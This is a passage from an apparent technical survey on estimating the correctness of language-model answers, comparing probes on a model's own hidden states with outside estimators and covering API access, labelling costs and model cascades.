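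Results for computer code are similar. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained self-probes to predict whether a program written by the same model would pass its tests. When they changed the programming language but drew the problems from the same source, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss-20b. The AUROC of the model's own probability that the program was correct, which needs no training on graded programs, changed by less than 0.005. For gpt-oss-20b it was 0.691 after the change, so the probe had lost its advantage. The remaining signal mostly identified hard problems. Among different programs for the same problem, every method had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64 after the change of language.

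How well a self-probe transfers also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) moved probes between three sets of factual questions without refitting them. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept 81% of its accuracy margin over always guessing the more common outcome, but transfer collapsed for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. Kazei suggests the difference comes from a stage of Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, but with three models this is only a conjecture.

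A self-probe is also harder to move to a new generator than an estimator that works from text, because the entries of two models' hidden states don't correspond. A model and its fine-tuned version are an exception. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained probes on the pretrained Mistral 7B to separate true from false statements and applied them to the instruction-tuned version. On six datasets, these probes were at most 0.16 percentage points less accurate than probes trained on the tuned version, and on two they were more than four points more accurate. A developer who updates a model by further training may be able to keep an existing probe, but switching to an unrelated model requires a new one.

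Once an estimator can no longer rank correct answers above wrong ones, it needs training on the new questions, and a handful of graded answers may not be enough. When Jafar and colleagues added between one and ten graded answers from the new medical collection to the training data, average AUROC fell slightly, from 0.619 to between 0.604 and 0.615. With 50 it rose to 0.641, below the 0.678 achieved with a random choice of 250 entries and no new grades. Fitting a new probe from scratch may make better use of so few examples. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* reports that its estimates of the correctness direction stopped improving after about fifty graded examples.

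## Controlled comparisons of the generator's own states with an outsider's

A self-probe needs white-box access and is hard to transfer to new questions or a new generator. It would still be useful if the generator's hidden states contained information about whether its answers are correct that no outsider could recover. Researchers call such information *privileged knowledge*.

A self-probe's AUROC, however high, can't show whether the generator's own hidden states predict its correctness better than another model's would. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a self-probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden states just before the model wrote a program. On 444 programming tasks, the probe predicted whether the program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, or 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length. But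 the tasks range from easy to hard, and another model's hidden states might encode that difficulty just as well, which Di Cicco did not test. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, few of the studies that predict the outcome of reasoning from hidden states control for problem difficulty.

A controlled comparison keeps the questions, grades and probe type the same and changes only the model that supplies the hidden states.

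### Two sibling models in 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to estimate, from a question alone, their probability of answering it correctly. The 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA. The researchers noted that the estimate might reflect only how hard a question is in general, rather than self-knowledge. They therefore compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

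On TriviaQA, A alone answered 650 questions correctly, and B alone answered 826. A averaged 0.463 confidence on its own group and 0.408 on B's, while B averaged 0.477 on its own group and 0.409 on A's. A difference in general difficulty can't explain this, because it would make both models more confident on the same group. But each model had also learned from the grades on its own past answers, so the gap in confidence could come from that record instead of anything special about the model's states.

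Another experiment separated these explanations by training each model on both sets of grades. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model that makes the estimate | A's correctness | B's correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

The two models predicted A's correctness equally well, but B predicted its own correctness better than A did. This pattern would arise if B were the better estimator overall and each model also had a small advantage on itself. If the two effects add up, each is about 0.013. The same calculation on the question-only half of Xiao and colleagues' swap experiment gives a self-advantage of about 0.01. Kadavath and colleagues called their result mixed but encouraging, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a model is the best judge of its own answers.

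Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give a reason to expect the generator to have little privileged knowledge of its own correctness. They found that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the recalled content is true. When a model retrieves a well-learned false association, its hidden states resemble those that produce a correct answer. A self-probe would then miss the same recurring errors that repeated sampling misses.

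### Self-probes and outside probes on the same questions

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison. Three models of similar size (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) each served as both generator and outsider. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which produces embeddings instead of answers, served only as an outsider. The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, without its supporting documents) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K).

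Each probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the question's last token, before the generator had written anything. Ashuach and colleagues probed every fifth layer, averaged the AUROCs over those layers, and calculated what they call the *premium gap*:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best outsider}}.$$

Comparing the self-probe with the best of several outsiders slightly favours the outsiders, because the best one's lead may be partly due to luck.

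On the full test sets, the self-probes had little or no advantage. In mathematics, both the other language models and the embedding model matched them. On factual questions, the self-probes were slightly better than the embedding model, but only Gemma's did better than the other language models. Gemma's states were also usually the best for predicting the other generators' correctness, so its lead may come from generally richer representations.

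Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe on an outsider's states can therefore predict the generator's success fairly well by detecting only whether the outsider would succeed. To remove this shortcut, they trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on the *disagreement subset*, where one model is right and the other wrong.

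The following results on factual questions come from an appendix that adds Qwen3-32B as both a generator and an outsider. Each cell gives the premium gap on all questions, then on disagreements.

| Generator | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017, +0.023 | +0.018, +0.034 | +0.021, +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002, +0.032 | 0.000, +0.018 | −0.012, +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005, +0.016 | −0.010, +0.015 | −0.007, +0.015 |
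| Qwen3-32B | −0.014, 0.000 | −0.010, +0.022 | −0.006, +0.015 |

The average gap was zero on all questions and 0.020 on disagreements. The gap on disagreements was statistically significant in all nine combinations of generator and factual dataset when Qwen3-32B was excluded from the outsiders, and in seven when it was included. On MATH, the self-probes did worse than the best outsider by 0.004 to 0.011, even on disagreements.

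The paper summarises the factual advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread as five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best outsider}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best outsider}}}.$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, so the distance must be 0.50. This puts the best outsider's AUROC at 0.50 and the self-probe's at about 0.53. The same arithmetic for the other factual cases gives roughly 0.46 to 0.56 for the outsiders and 0.49 to 0.57 for the self-probes. The self-probes therefore do better than the outsiders on disagreements, but they are still close to chance. On the full test sets, the outsiders had AUROCs of roughly 0.72 to 0.81.

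### Whether disagreements handicap the outsider

An invented example with 1,000 questions and 80% agreement shows how the choice of questions affects the result.

| | Outsider right | Outsider wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generator right | 600 | 100 |
| Generator wrong | 100 | 200 |

Suppose an outside probe perfectly predicts whether the outsider answers correctly, and a user treats its output as a prediction about the generator. Out of 1,000 questions, the prediction is wrong only on the 200 where the models disagree, meaning that one is right and the other is wrong. Its AUROC for the generator's correctness is 0.76 on the full set and 0 on the disagreements. Now suppose a self-probe also misjudges 100 of the generator's 700 right answers and 100 of its 300 wrong ones, but is no more likely to err when the two models disagree. Its AUROC is 0.76 on both sets. AUROC on the full set can't distinguish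 these two probes, although only the self-probe contains information specific to the generator.

The example also shows that selecting disagreements inherently handicaps the outside probe. On these questions, the generator is right exactly when the outsider is wrong, so anything the probe has learned about the outsider's own success makes its predictions worse. This could produce a gap even if the generator had no privileged knowledge. Suppose the generator's states encode only a question's general difficulty, while the outsider's states also encode whether the outsider will succeed. The outside probe would use both signals, since both help on the full set, and would then do worse than the self-probe on disagreements.

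In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues answer a different objection, that disagreements are just harder questions. They argue that greater difficulty would hurt both probes equally, whereas the outside probes lost much more. This is a reasonable reply about difficulty, but the handicap would also make the outside probes lose more.

The mathematics result is better evidence that the self-probe's advantage is not purely an artefact of selecting disagreements. The researchers selected disagreements in the same way, and there were proportionally more of them, yet there was no gap between self-probes and outside probes on MATH. On GSM1K, the outside probes mostly did better, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. Selection alone is therefore not enough to give the self-probe an advantage, though it could still do so on factual questions if the outsiders' states encode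 their own success there and not in mathematics.

Even that explanation requires some model's states to contain information specific to its own success. A gap appears with each of the four models as the generator, so such information probably exists, though its effect seems small. If the outside probes relied mainly on the outsider's own success, their AUROCs on disagreements would be far below 0.5, as in the example. The actual values are near 0.5, as expected if the probes detect mostly shared difficulty.

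Comparing the self-probes with the embedding model avoids the selection. The embedding model gives no answers, so it has no pattern of right and wrong answers that could match the generator's. On the full test sets, the self-probes had a small advantage over it on factual questions and none in mathematics, the same pattern as on the disagreements. This is only supporting evidence, because the embedding model may encode less about people and places than a chat model does.

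The gap on the full test set is more relevant to someone who wants to estimate a generator's confidence, because it shows how much they would gain from model-specific information. The gap on disagreements, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, helps establish that this information exists. But a user can't identify those questions in advance, even though they can notice when two models give different answers.

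### Where the advantage appears in the network

Averaging over layers hides a clear trend in the factual results. On disagreements, the premium gap is near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, becomes reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and grows toward the end of the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the later layers reflect how well the model is retrieving a particular fact, which would differ between models. In mathematics, no depth gives a consistent advantage.

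When the researchers compared each model's best layer instead of the average across layers, the factual gaps on disagreements rose to between 0.030 and 0.081 for the three smaller generators. These figures are somewhat optimistic if the best layers were chosen on the same data. On the full test sets, the best-layer gaps were within 0.012 of zero for every generator except Gemma, whose lead was 0.011 to 0.031. Averaging in weak layers therefore doesn't fully explain the lack of an advantage on ordinary questions.

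The Qwen3-32B results most closely match the situation of a user with a small auxiliary model, because this generator had about four times as many parameters as the outsiders. Its larger hidden states should favour its own probe. Yet on the full factual test sets, the best outsider beat the self-probe by 0.006 to 0.014 when averaged over layers, and the two were nearly equal at their best layers. The self-probe did have a significant layer-averaged advantage on disagreements in TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but not in Mintaka.

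### What a self-probe detects

Much of the self-probes' signal comes from familiarity with the subject. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into a sentence beginning "This text discusses...", and trained new probes on the generator's states for that sentence. On the three factual datasets, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' AUROC above chance. On MATH they kept 76%, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate the topic. On GSM1K the AUROC fell to 0.49, since the nouns in a word problem give little information about the calculation it requires. An outside model can encode the same topics, which would explain why the self-probe adds so little beyond it.

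Hidden states after the answer may contain information more specific to the model: whether it would judge its own answer correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated this judgement from actual correctness in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one example, the model answers 197 to 14 × 14 and then, in a separate prompt, gives a probability of 86% that this is correct. Lu compared the hidden states at the end of such confidently endorsed errors with those at the end of correct answers that the model confidently rejected.

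A probe that detects correctness should score correct answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu fitted a simple probe, the difference between the average states for correct and wrong answers, on either mathematics or questions about film actors. When Lu tested each probe on the other subject, the endorsed errors ranked higher in all eight comparisons. The part of the signal that carried over between subjects followed the model's own verdict rather than the truth.

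Such a signal is specific to the generator but adds little for a user who can ask the generator whether its answer is correct. Lu's result suggests that a self-probe may fail on the confident errors that a user most needs to catch. It doesn't show how often a self-probe fails this way in ordinary use, because Lu examined only questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers, and kept only confident verdicts.

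### What hidden states add to the visible output

A practical way to measure the value of white-box access is to build the best possible estimator without hidden states, then add them and see how much it improves. Li, Ma and Wang did this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. Their baseline combined five kinds of information: which answer the model chose, surface features such as length, the text of the answer, the prompt, and confidence signals including token probabilities and agreement between samples. They trained one classifier on each kind and another to combine the five scores. The full estimator added a sixth score, from a probe on the generator's hidden states.

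In the open-ended task, the generator had to recall the catalogue number of a cyberattack technique or software weakness. An answer counted as an error if it contained a number that isn't in the catalogue, so a real number for the wrong technique could pass. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The table gives AUROCs. The multiple-choice baseline includes the complete response.

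| Task and generator | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Open-ended, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

The paper's main gains are about 0.004 for the open-ended task and 0.039 for multiple choice. The gains differ tenfold mostly because the baseline left less room for improvement on the open-ended task. There, the catalogue number alone gave Qwen an AUROC of 0.983, because a classifier can learn which numbers tend to be invented. Each of the four gains in the table closes between 14% and 17% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

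The gain also depends on how complete the baseline is. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, it was 0.060 when the baseline contained only the text of the chosen option and 0.039 when it also contained Llama's written explanation. For both generators, removing the confidence signals increased the measured gain from hidden states but lowered the combined estimator's AUROC. A paper can therefore report a large gain from hidden states just by using a weak baseline.

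Even the gain of 0.039 does not measure privileged knowledge, because the baseline did not include another language model's hidden states. A second model that processed the same question and answer might supply some of the same information. For example, if Llama chooses option B while its hidden states favour C, a second model that encodes the right answer could also lower the score.

Two other studies found gains of similar size with more uncertainty. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) examined a related target, whether a model's answers to physics problems are sensitive to misleading shortcuts. Hidden states raised the AUROC of a combined baseline from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. Partway through a response,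 before the model stated an answer, hidden states added about 0.05 to a baseline of token probabilities and question features.

That second gain nearly disappeared when the comparison included a simple outside classifier that used only weighted word counts from the first 48 tokens of the response. This classifier came within 0.014 of the estimator with hidden states (interval −0.023 to 0.050) when both also had information about difficulty. The word counts did as well as the hidden states at telling right from wrong attempts at the same question.

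### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

A generator's hidden states can contain information about that particular model that is not private. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* tested this with about 4,000 problems from school mathematics competitions, each with a difficulty score calculated from students' results. The researchers trained one set of self-probes to predict this score and another to predict how often the model would solve each problem. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual values.

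| Model | Difficulty for students | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The states before the answer thus predicted what students find hard better than they predicted what the model would get wrong. Noisier targets may explain part of the difference, because the researchers estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from only five attempts per problem. Still, at every reasoning level, a probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did, so what is hard for the model differs from what is hard for people.

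This doesn't show that an outsider would do worse, because the study had no outside probe. An outsider trained on GPT-OSS's graded answers could also learn that the model does well on long algebra and poorly on geometry. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* gives some reason to expect an outsider to succeed, because its probes on four reasoning models ranked problems by difficulty in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.926 between any two models. This fits the finding by Ashuach and colleagues that outsiders predict a generator's success in mathematics as well as its own states do.

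### The same test in studies of introspection

Research on whether language models can introspect applies the same standard, that a model must predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, then asked both to predict properties of Llama's responses to new prompts, such as the second character. Llama was right 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own responses better than Llama did, so the result doesn't depend on one model being stronger.

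The advantage is not general. Llama had none in predicting whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature than another model given the same prompt and text. They also require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no self-advantage when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's answers.

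Binder and colleagues point out that their task differs from confidence estimation. A model can work out the second character of its output by internally computing the output, but whether an answer is true also depends on the world. Privileged access to what it will write therefore gives a model only part of what it needs to predict whether its answer will be correct.

Their results also suggest that the contrast between facts and mathematics may depend less on the subject than on the length of the answer. Models predicted properties of long responses, such as a film review, no better than a simple guess, perhaps because they can't compute a long response internally before writing it. *Masked by Consensus* limited factual answers to 32 tokens and mathematical ones to 2,048. At the end of a factual question, the model may already have retrieved its answer, whereas a mathematical answer still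 depends on hundreds of unwritten steps. The declining correlations for GPT-OSS at higher reasoning levels fit this explanation. Researchers could test it by comparing self-probes and outside probes on mathematics that the model answers in one token and on factual questions that it answers after long reasoning.

### The size of the advantage

On ordinary questions, using the generator's own states instead of a comparable outsider's raises AUROC by about 0.01. Results from the two sibling models and the swap experiment imply roughly the same gain, and in Liu and colleagues' comparison of access levels, the generator's states scored 0.013 higher on average than an observer's. The average advantage disappears when the generator is compared with the best of several outsiders, as in *Masked by Consensus*. The generator's advantage is clearest for short factual answers, in the middle and later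 layers, on questions where the models' knowledge differs.

A better outsider can easily outweigh such a small advantage, as the largest observer usually did in the experiment by Mrykhin and Malykh.

None of these comparisons pairs a frontier generator with a much weaker outsider. In such a pair, when only one model answered correctly, it would usually be the generator, so the outsider's success would be a poorer guide to the generator's. The outside probe would then depend more on the generator's graded answers to learn which questions the generator gets wrong.

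## How access, cost and use decide the method

When the generator is closed, the choice of method depends first on what the provider's API returns. It then depends on how many graded answers are available, how many questions there are, and what the confidence estimate is for.

### What a commercial API returns

Access differs between providers and even between one provider's models, and users may get little from the strongest generators. For example, in late 2026 OpenAI's API can return the log-probability of each token, with up to 20 alternatives per position, but only when the model answers without reasoning first. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support "none", and according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, neither do GPT-6.2 Astra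 and GPT-6.2 Sol. Users of these four models therefore have only black-box access.

Three cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, do accept "none". Their probabilities would then describe an answer written without reasoning, which is likely to be less accurate on hard questions. Such a model could serve as a surrogate for a stronger model in the same family, but this idea is untested. A trial request is a sensible first step, since a developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* describes GPT-5 models returning error messages instead of log-probabilities.

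The same rule prevents users from setting the temperature. They can still sample repeatedly, but they can't raise the temperature to make the samples more varied, or lower it to near zero to get the kind of responses that Cui and colleagues used for distillation.

OpenAI's API also withholds the text of the reasoning, so an observer can't check the steps that led to the answer. Developers can get a summary, as OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains. The API does report how many reasoning tokens the model used. A trained estimator could use that count as an input, because harder problems tend to need more reasoning, but no study described here has tested this. By contrast, users of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss can read its raw reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, and can probe its hidden states.

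Two other restrictions affect trained estimators. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra, so a user can't turn that model into a correctness model for its own answers. A provider's terms of service may also restrict training other models on its outputs. Such terms are most likely to affect a distilled surrogate, but anyone who trains on a generator's answers should check the terms before collecting the answers.

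The table shows which methods each kind of access allows. Each of the first four rows includes the methods above it.

| What the user has | Methods it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no graded answers | Stated confidence, repeated sampling, a surrogate, a ready-made checker if there is a source | The user can't test the estimates or choose a threshold from data |
| Text only, some graded answers | Recalibration, question-only probes, APRICOT, observer probes, correctness models | The estimator may fail on new kinds of question |
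| Token probabilities | Answer probability, calibration against a pretrained model, classifiers on follow-up questions | OpenAI withholds them when its models reason |
| An open generator | Self-probes | The gain over a comparable observer is usually small |
| A service that routes among several generators | A pooled correctness model, or an assessor that uses each generator's results on a short test | One generator's unusual weaknesses are easy to miss |

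A routing service may not disclose which generator answered. A pooled correctness model can tolerate this, because it hardly depends on the generator's name.

### The cost of labels and the cost of samples

Labeling 10,000 questions to train an estimator takes 10,000 generator calls, as many as drawing five extra samples for each of 2,000 later questions. The trained estimator therefore becomes cheaper than sampling after 2,000 questions, ignoring the cost of grading and of running the auxiliary model.

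With grading included, the break-even number of questions is

$$Q = \frac{N\,(c_{\text{label}} + g)}{K\,c},$$

where $N$ is the number of graded answers, $c_{\text{label}}$ the cost of generating one of them, $g$ the cost of grading it, $K$ the number of extra samples per question and $c$ the cost of one sample.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 50% discount for batches. At those prices, a call with a 200-token question and 1,000 tokens of output, including reasoning, costs 5.2 cents, or 2.6 cents in a batch. Labelling can use the batch price because nobody is waiting for the answers, but extra samples for a live question usually can't. If a person earning $30 an hour grades one answer a minute, each grade costs 50 cents.

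| Graded answers | Grading | One-off cost | Break-even against five extra samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Automatic, at no cost | $260 | 1,000 questions |
| 10,000 | By hand | $5,260 | about 20,200 questions |
| 1,000 | By hand | $526 | about 2,000 questions |

Grading by hand costs far more than generating the answers, so the number of labels matters more than the price of the generator. A user with a log of past answers pays only for the grading. The break-even point also depends on the alternative method. Del and colleagues tested a combination of stated confidence and two-sample agreement that needs only one extra sample. Against that method, the last row's break-even point rises to about 10,000 questions.

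Trained estimators become more attractive when the model reasons at length, because each extra sample repeats the reasoning. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. If the model writes 10,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000, five extra samples per question cost about $2.50. Avoiding those samples would recover the cost of hand-grading 1,000 answers to train an estimator after about 300 questions.

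The main designs differ widely in the number of labels they have used and in the work they need for each new question.

| Design | Graded answers in the experiments | Work per new question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0 | A few extra tokens or one short call |
| Repeated sampling | 0 | One full generator call per extra sample |
| Surrogate that scores the answer | 0 | One pass through an open model |
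| APRICOT | 12,000 per generator and dataset | One pass through a small encoder |
| Grounding Probe | 15,090 | One pass through a model of 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Pooled correctness model | About 80,000 over eight generators, none for a new one | One pass through a model of 8 billion parameters |
| Assessor with a short test | 100 for a new generator, plus older generators' records | One embedding and a small classifier |

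The researchers used these numbers, but the results of Kapoor and colleagues suggest that far fewer may be enough. Waiting time also differs from cost. Extra samples can run in parallel with the original answer, whereas an observer can start only once the answer is complete.

### When the provider changes the model

Labelling data to train an estimator is worthwhile only if the estimator gets enough use before the generator changes. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers can lock in a snapshot of a model to keep its behaviour consistent. Many older models have dated snapshots, but the list for GPT-6 Astra contains only the undated name "gpt-6-astra", so a developer can't tell from the name whether the model has changed. Other names are aliases, which can later point to a different model. For example, OpenAI sends requests for "gpt-5.6" to GPT-5.6 Sol.

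Providers eventually retire even fixed model versions. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the GPT-5 snapshot dated August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. The GPT-4.1 snapshot dated April 2025 shuts down on 14 January 2027, after 21 months.

Estimators respond differently when the generator changes. A question-only probe gives each question the same score as before, even if the new generator can now answer it. If the old generator was right on 80% of questions, the new one is right on 90%, and the scores still average 0.80, the expected calibration error (ECE) is at least 0.10. An estimator that also reads the answer can partly adjust because it scores the new generator's answers. It will often still rank answers to familiar questions well, but the user should grade some new answers to check.

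A user can check for unannounced changes to the model by running a fixed set of graded questions at regular intervals. With 400 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points. Such a set would reveal a large change in accuracy but could miss a small one, or one confined to a single subject.

### Abstaining, warning and escalating

A system that can abstain needs a confidence threshold, which depends on how harmful a wrong answer is relative to the benefit of a correct one. Suppose a correct answer gains one point and a wrong one loses four. Giving an answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected value of $p - 4(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ exceeds 0.8. Calibration then matters mainly around 0.8, because the system withholds a poor answer whether its estimated confidence is 0.3 or 0.5.

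A warning lets the user read the answer and decide whether to trust it. If the warning includes a number, calibration matters over the whole range, because the user may treat 0.5 and 0.7 differently. When errors are rare, AUROC understates the effect of false alarms. If most flagged answers turn out to be correct, as in the Grounding Probe example with GPT-4's responses, users may learn to ignore the flags.

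Escalation passes a question from a small model to a larger one. This changes the target, since the larger model may fail as well. Suppose the small model has a 30% chance of being right on question A and the large model 35%. On question B, the chances are 60% and 95%. A rule based on the small model's confidence escalates A first, for a gain of 5 points. Escalating B would gain 35. The best rule ranks questions by

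$$P(\text{large model correct}) - P(\text{small model correct})$$

and escalates while the gain is worth the price of the call.

Moslem and Kelleher (2026) distinguish two designs in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*. *Routing* picks one model based on the question, before any model answers. *Cascading* runs the small model first and calls a larger one only if the first answer seems inadequate. A cascade has more information, but each escalated question incurs the cost of both models.

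### Estimating the large model's confidence before calling it

A cascade normally has no information about how the large model would do. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, added that information without calling the large model on each question. They used Llama 2 13B as the small model and Llama 2 70B as the large one, on multiple-choice questions.

The researchers ran the large model once on a set of training questions and measured the entropy of its probabilities over the answer options. They sorted the questions into ten bins by entropy and computed the large model's accuracy in each. They then fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, an encoder with 86 million parameters, to predict from a question's text the large model's accuracy in that question's bin. They also applied the small model's output layer to several of its intermediate layers, which gave a rough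 probability for each answer option at each layer. A random forest combined these probabilities with DeBERTa's prediction to estimate the chance that the small model was wrong and the large one right.

The new method matched the accuracy of a cascade that used only the small model's highest answer probability, while escalating fewer questions. When that cascade escalated 20% of questions, the new method escalated between 8.6% and 17.8%, depending on the dataset. The largest reduction was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the share escalated fell by 62%, from 40% to 15.1%. Warren and Dras report a reduction of up to 42.5% in escalated questions, but that figure is the estimated saving in total computation.

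The BoolQ result also gives little reason to predict the large model's confidence, because the cascade did slightly better there without the prediction. The saving came from using the small model's intermediate layers. The prediction helped on the other exam-style sets, most of all on MMLU, but slightly lowered performance on CommonsenseQA. Replacing it with the large model's real confidence would have improved MMLU and CommonsenseQA only a little more, so a better auxiliary model could add only a limited gain.

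The auxiliary model predicted the large model's correctness on MMLU with an AUROC of 0.724, but it was poorly calibrated. Training it on a quarter of the data barely reduced the cascade's performance on MMLU. The training method requires the large model's token probabilities, so it won't work unchanged with GPT-6 Astra. A user could train the encoder on graded answers instead, which would make it a question-only estimator.

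### Errors that the larger model would fix

A small model's uncertainty is the least reliable sign that escalating to a larger model will help when the question is hard. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) paired small and larger versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 and tested them in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They defined the small model's confidence as the gap in probability between its top two options, and measured how well low confidence identified errors that the larger model corrected.

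The mean AUC was 0.705 for classifying topics and 0.612 for reading comprehension, but only 0.510 for MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions. For two of the three model families, escalating the least confident half of those questions to a larger model was no better than escalating a random half. Better selection could have helped, because the larger models corrected 15% to 18% of all answers.

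The AUC is low partly because it measures how well low confidence identifies the errors that the larger model would correct, rather than all of the small model's errors. In roughly the study's proportions, the small model would answer 18 of 100 questions correctly, the larger model would correct 16 of its errors, and both would fail on the other 66. A confidence score that perfectly separated the small model's right answers from its wrong ones, but gave all the wrong ones the same score, would rank the 16 useful escalations above the 18 right answers and tie them with the 66 shared failures. Its AUC would be only (18 + 33)/84, or 0.61. The small models' actual confidence scores separated right from wrong answers less well than this. On the fifth of questions where the models were most confident, 63% to 86% of their answers were wrong.

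All the models had 1 to 4 billion parameters and had to choose an option immediately, without written reasoning. Even the larger ones got only 24% to 29% of the reasoning questions right. A stronger pair that reasons first could produce a better signal, so the result is more a reason to test a cascade on hard questions than evidence that confidence can't guide one.

The time a cascade saves in practice also depends on which questions it escalates. With 25% escalated, the cascades took 28% to 58% less time than running the larger model on everything. With 50% escalated, they took 1% to 32% less time, partly because low-confidence inputs can be unusually long.

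With a single threshold and a 50% budget, the share of questions escalated also differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. English had the lowest share on average, at 44%. Giving each language the same quota removed the gap in escalation, and overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the single threshold in seven of nine comparisons. However, the quotas didn't consistently narrow the differences in accuracy between languages.

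### When a trained estimator is not worth its labels

If the generator is a small model that the user runs locally, its token probabilities are available without extra computation. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, compared the average log-probability of an answer's tokens with a logistic regression on question embeddings, trained on about 1,000 graded answers. The generators were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

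| Mean AUROC | Log-probability, no labels | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.681 | 0.662 |
| TriviaQA | 0.782 | 0.546 |

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the trained classifier gained little from its labels. Its results were erratic with 100 or fewer examples and levelled off between 250 and 500. Nguyen's abstract states that the classifier never exceeded the log-probability, but for Llama the classifier scored 0.662 and the log-probability 0.650, which is effectively a tie. On TriviaQA the classifier fell almost to chance, as the other question-only estimators did when researchers tested them on a new dataset.

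The classifier never received the answer, so the comparison doesn't show that training an observer or a correctness model would waste labels. It also doesn't help with a closed generator that returns no probabilities. Nguyen concludes that training is justified only if the questions come from a known and stable source, the decision must be made before the answer is generated, and the estimator won't have to work on other datasets. Under those conditions, the classifier has a real speed advantage, since it took under a millisecond, apparently not counting the embedding, while generating an answer to get its log-probability took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds.

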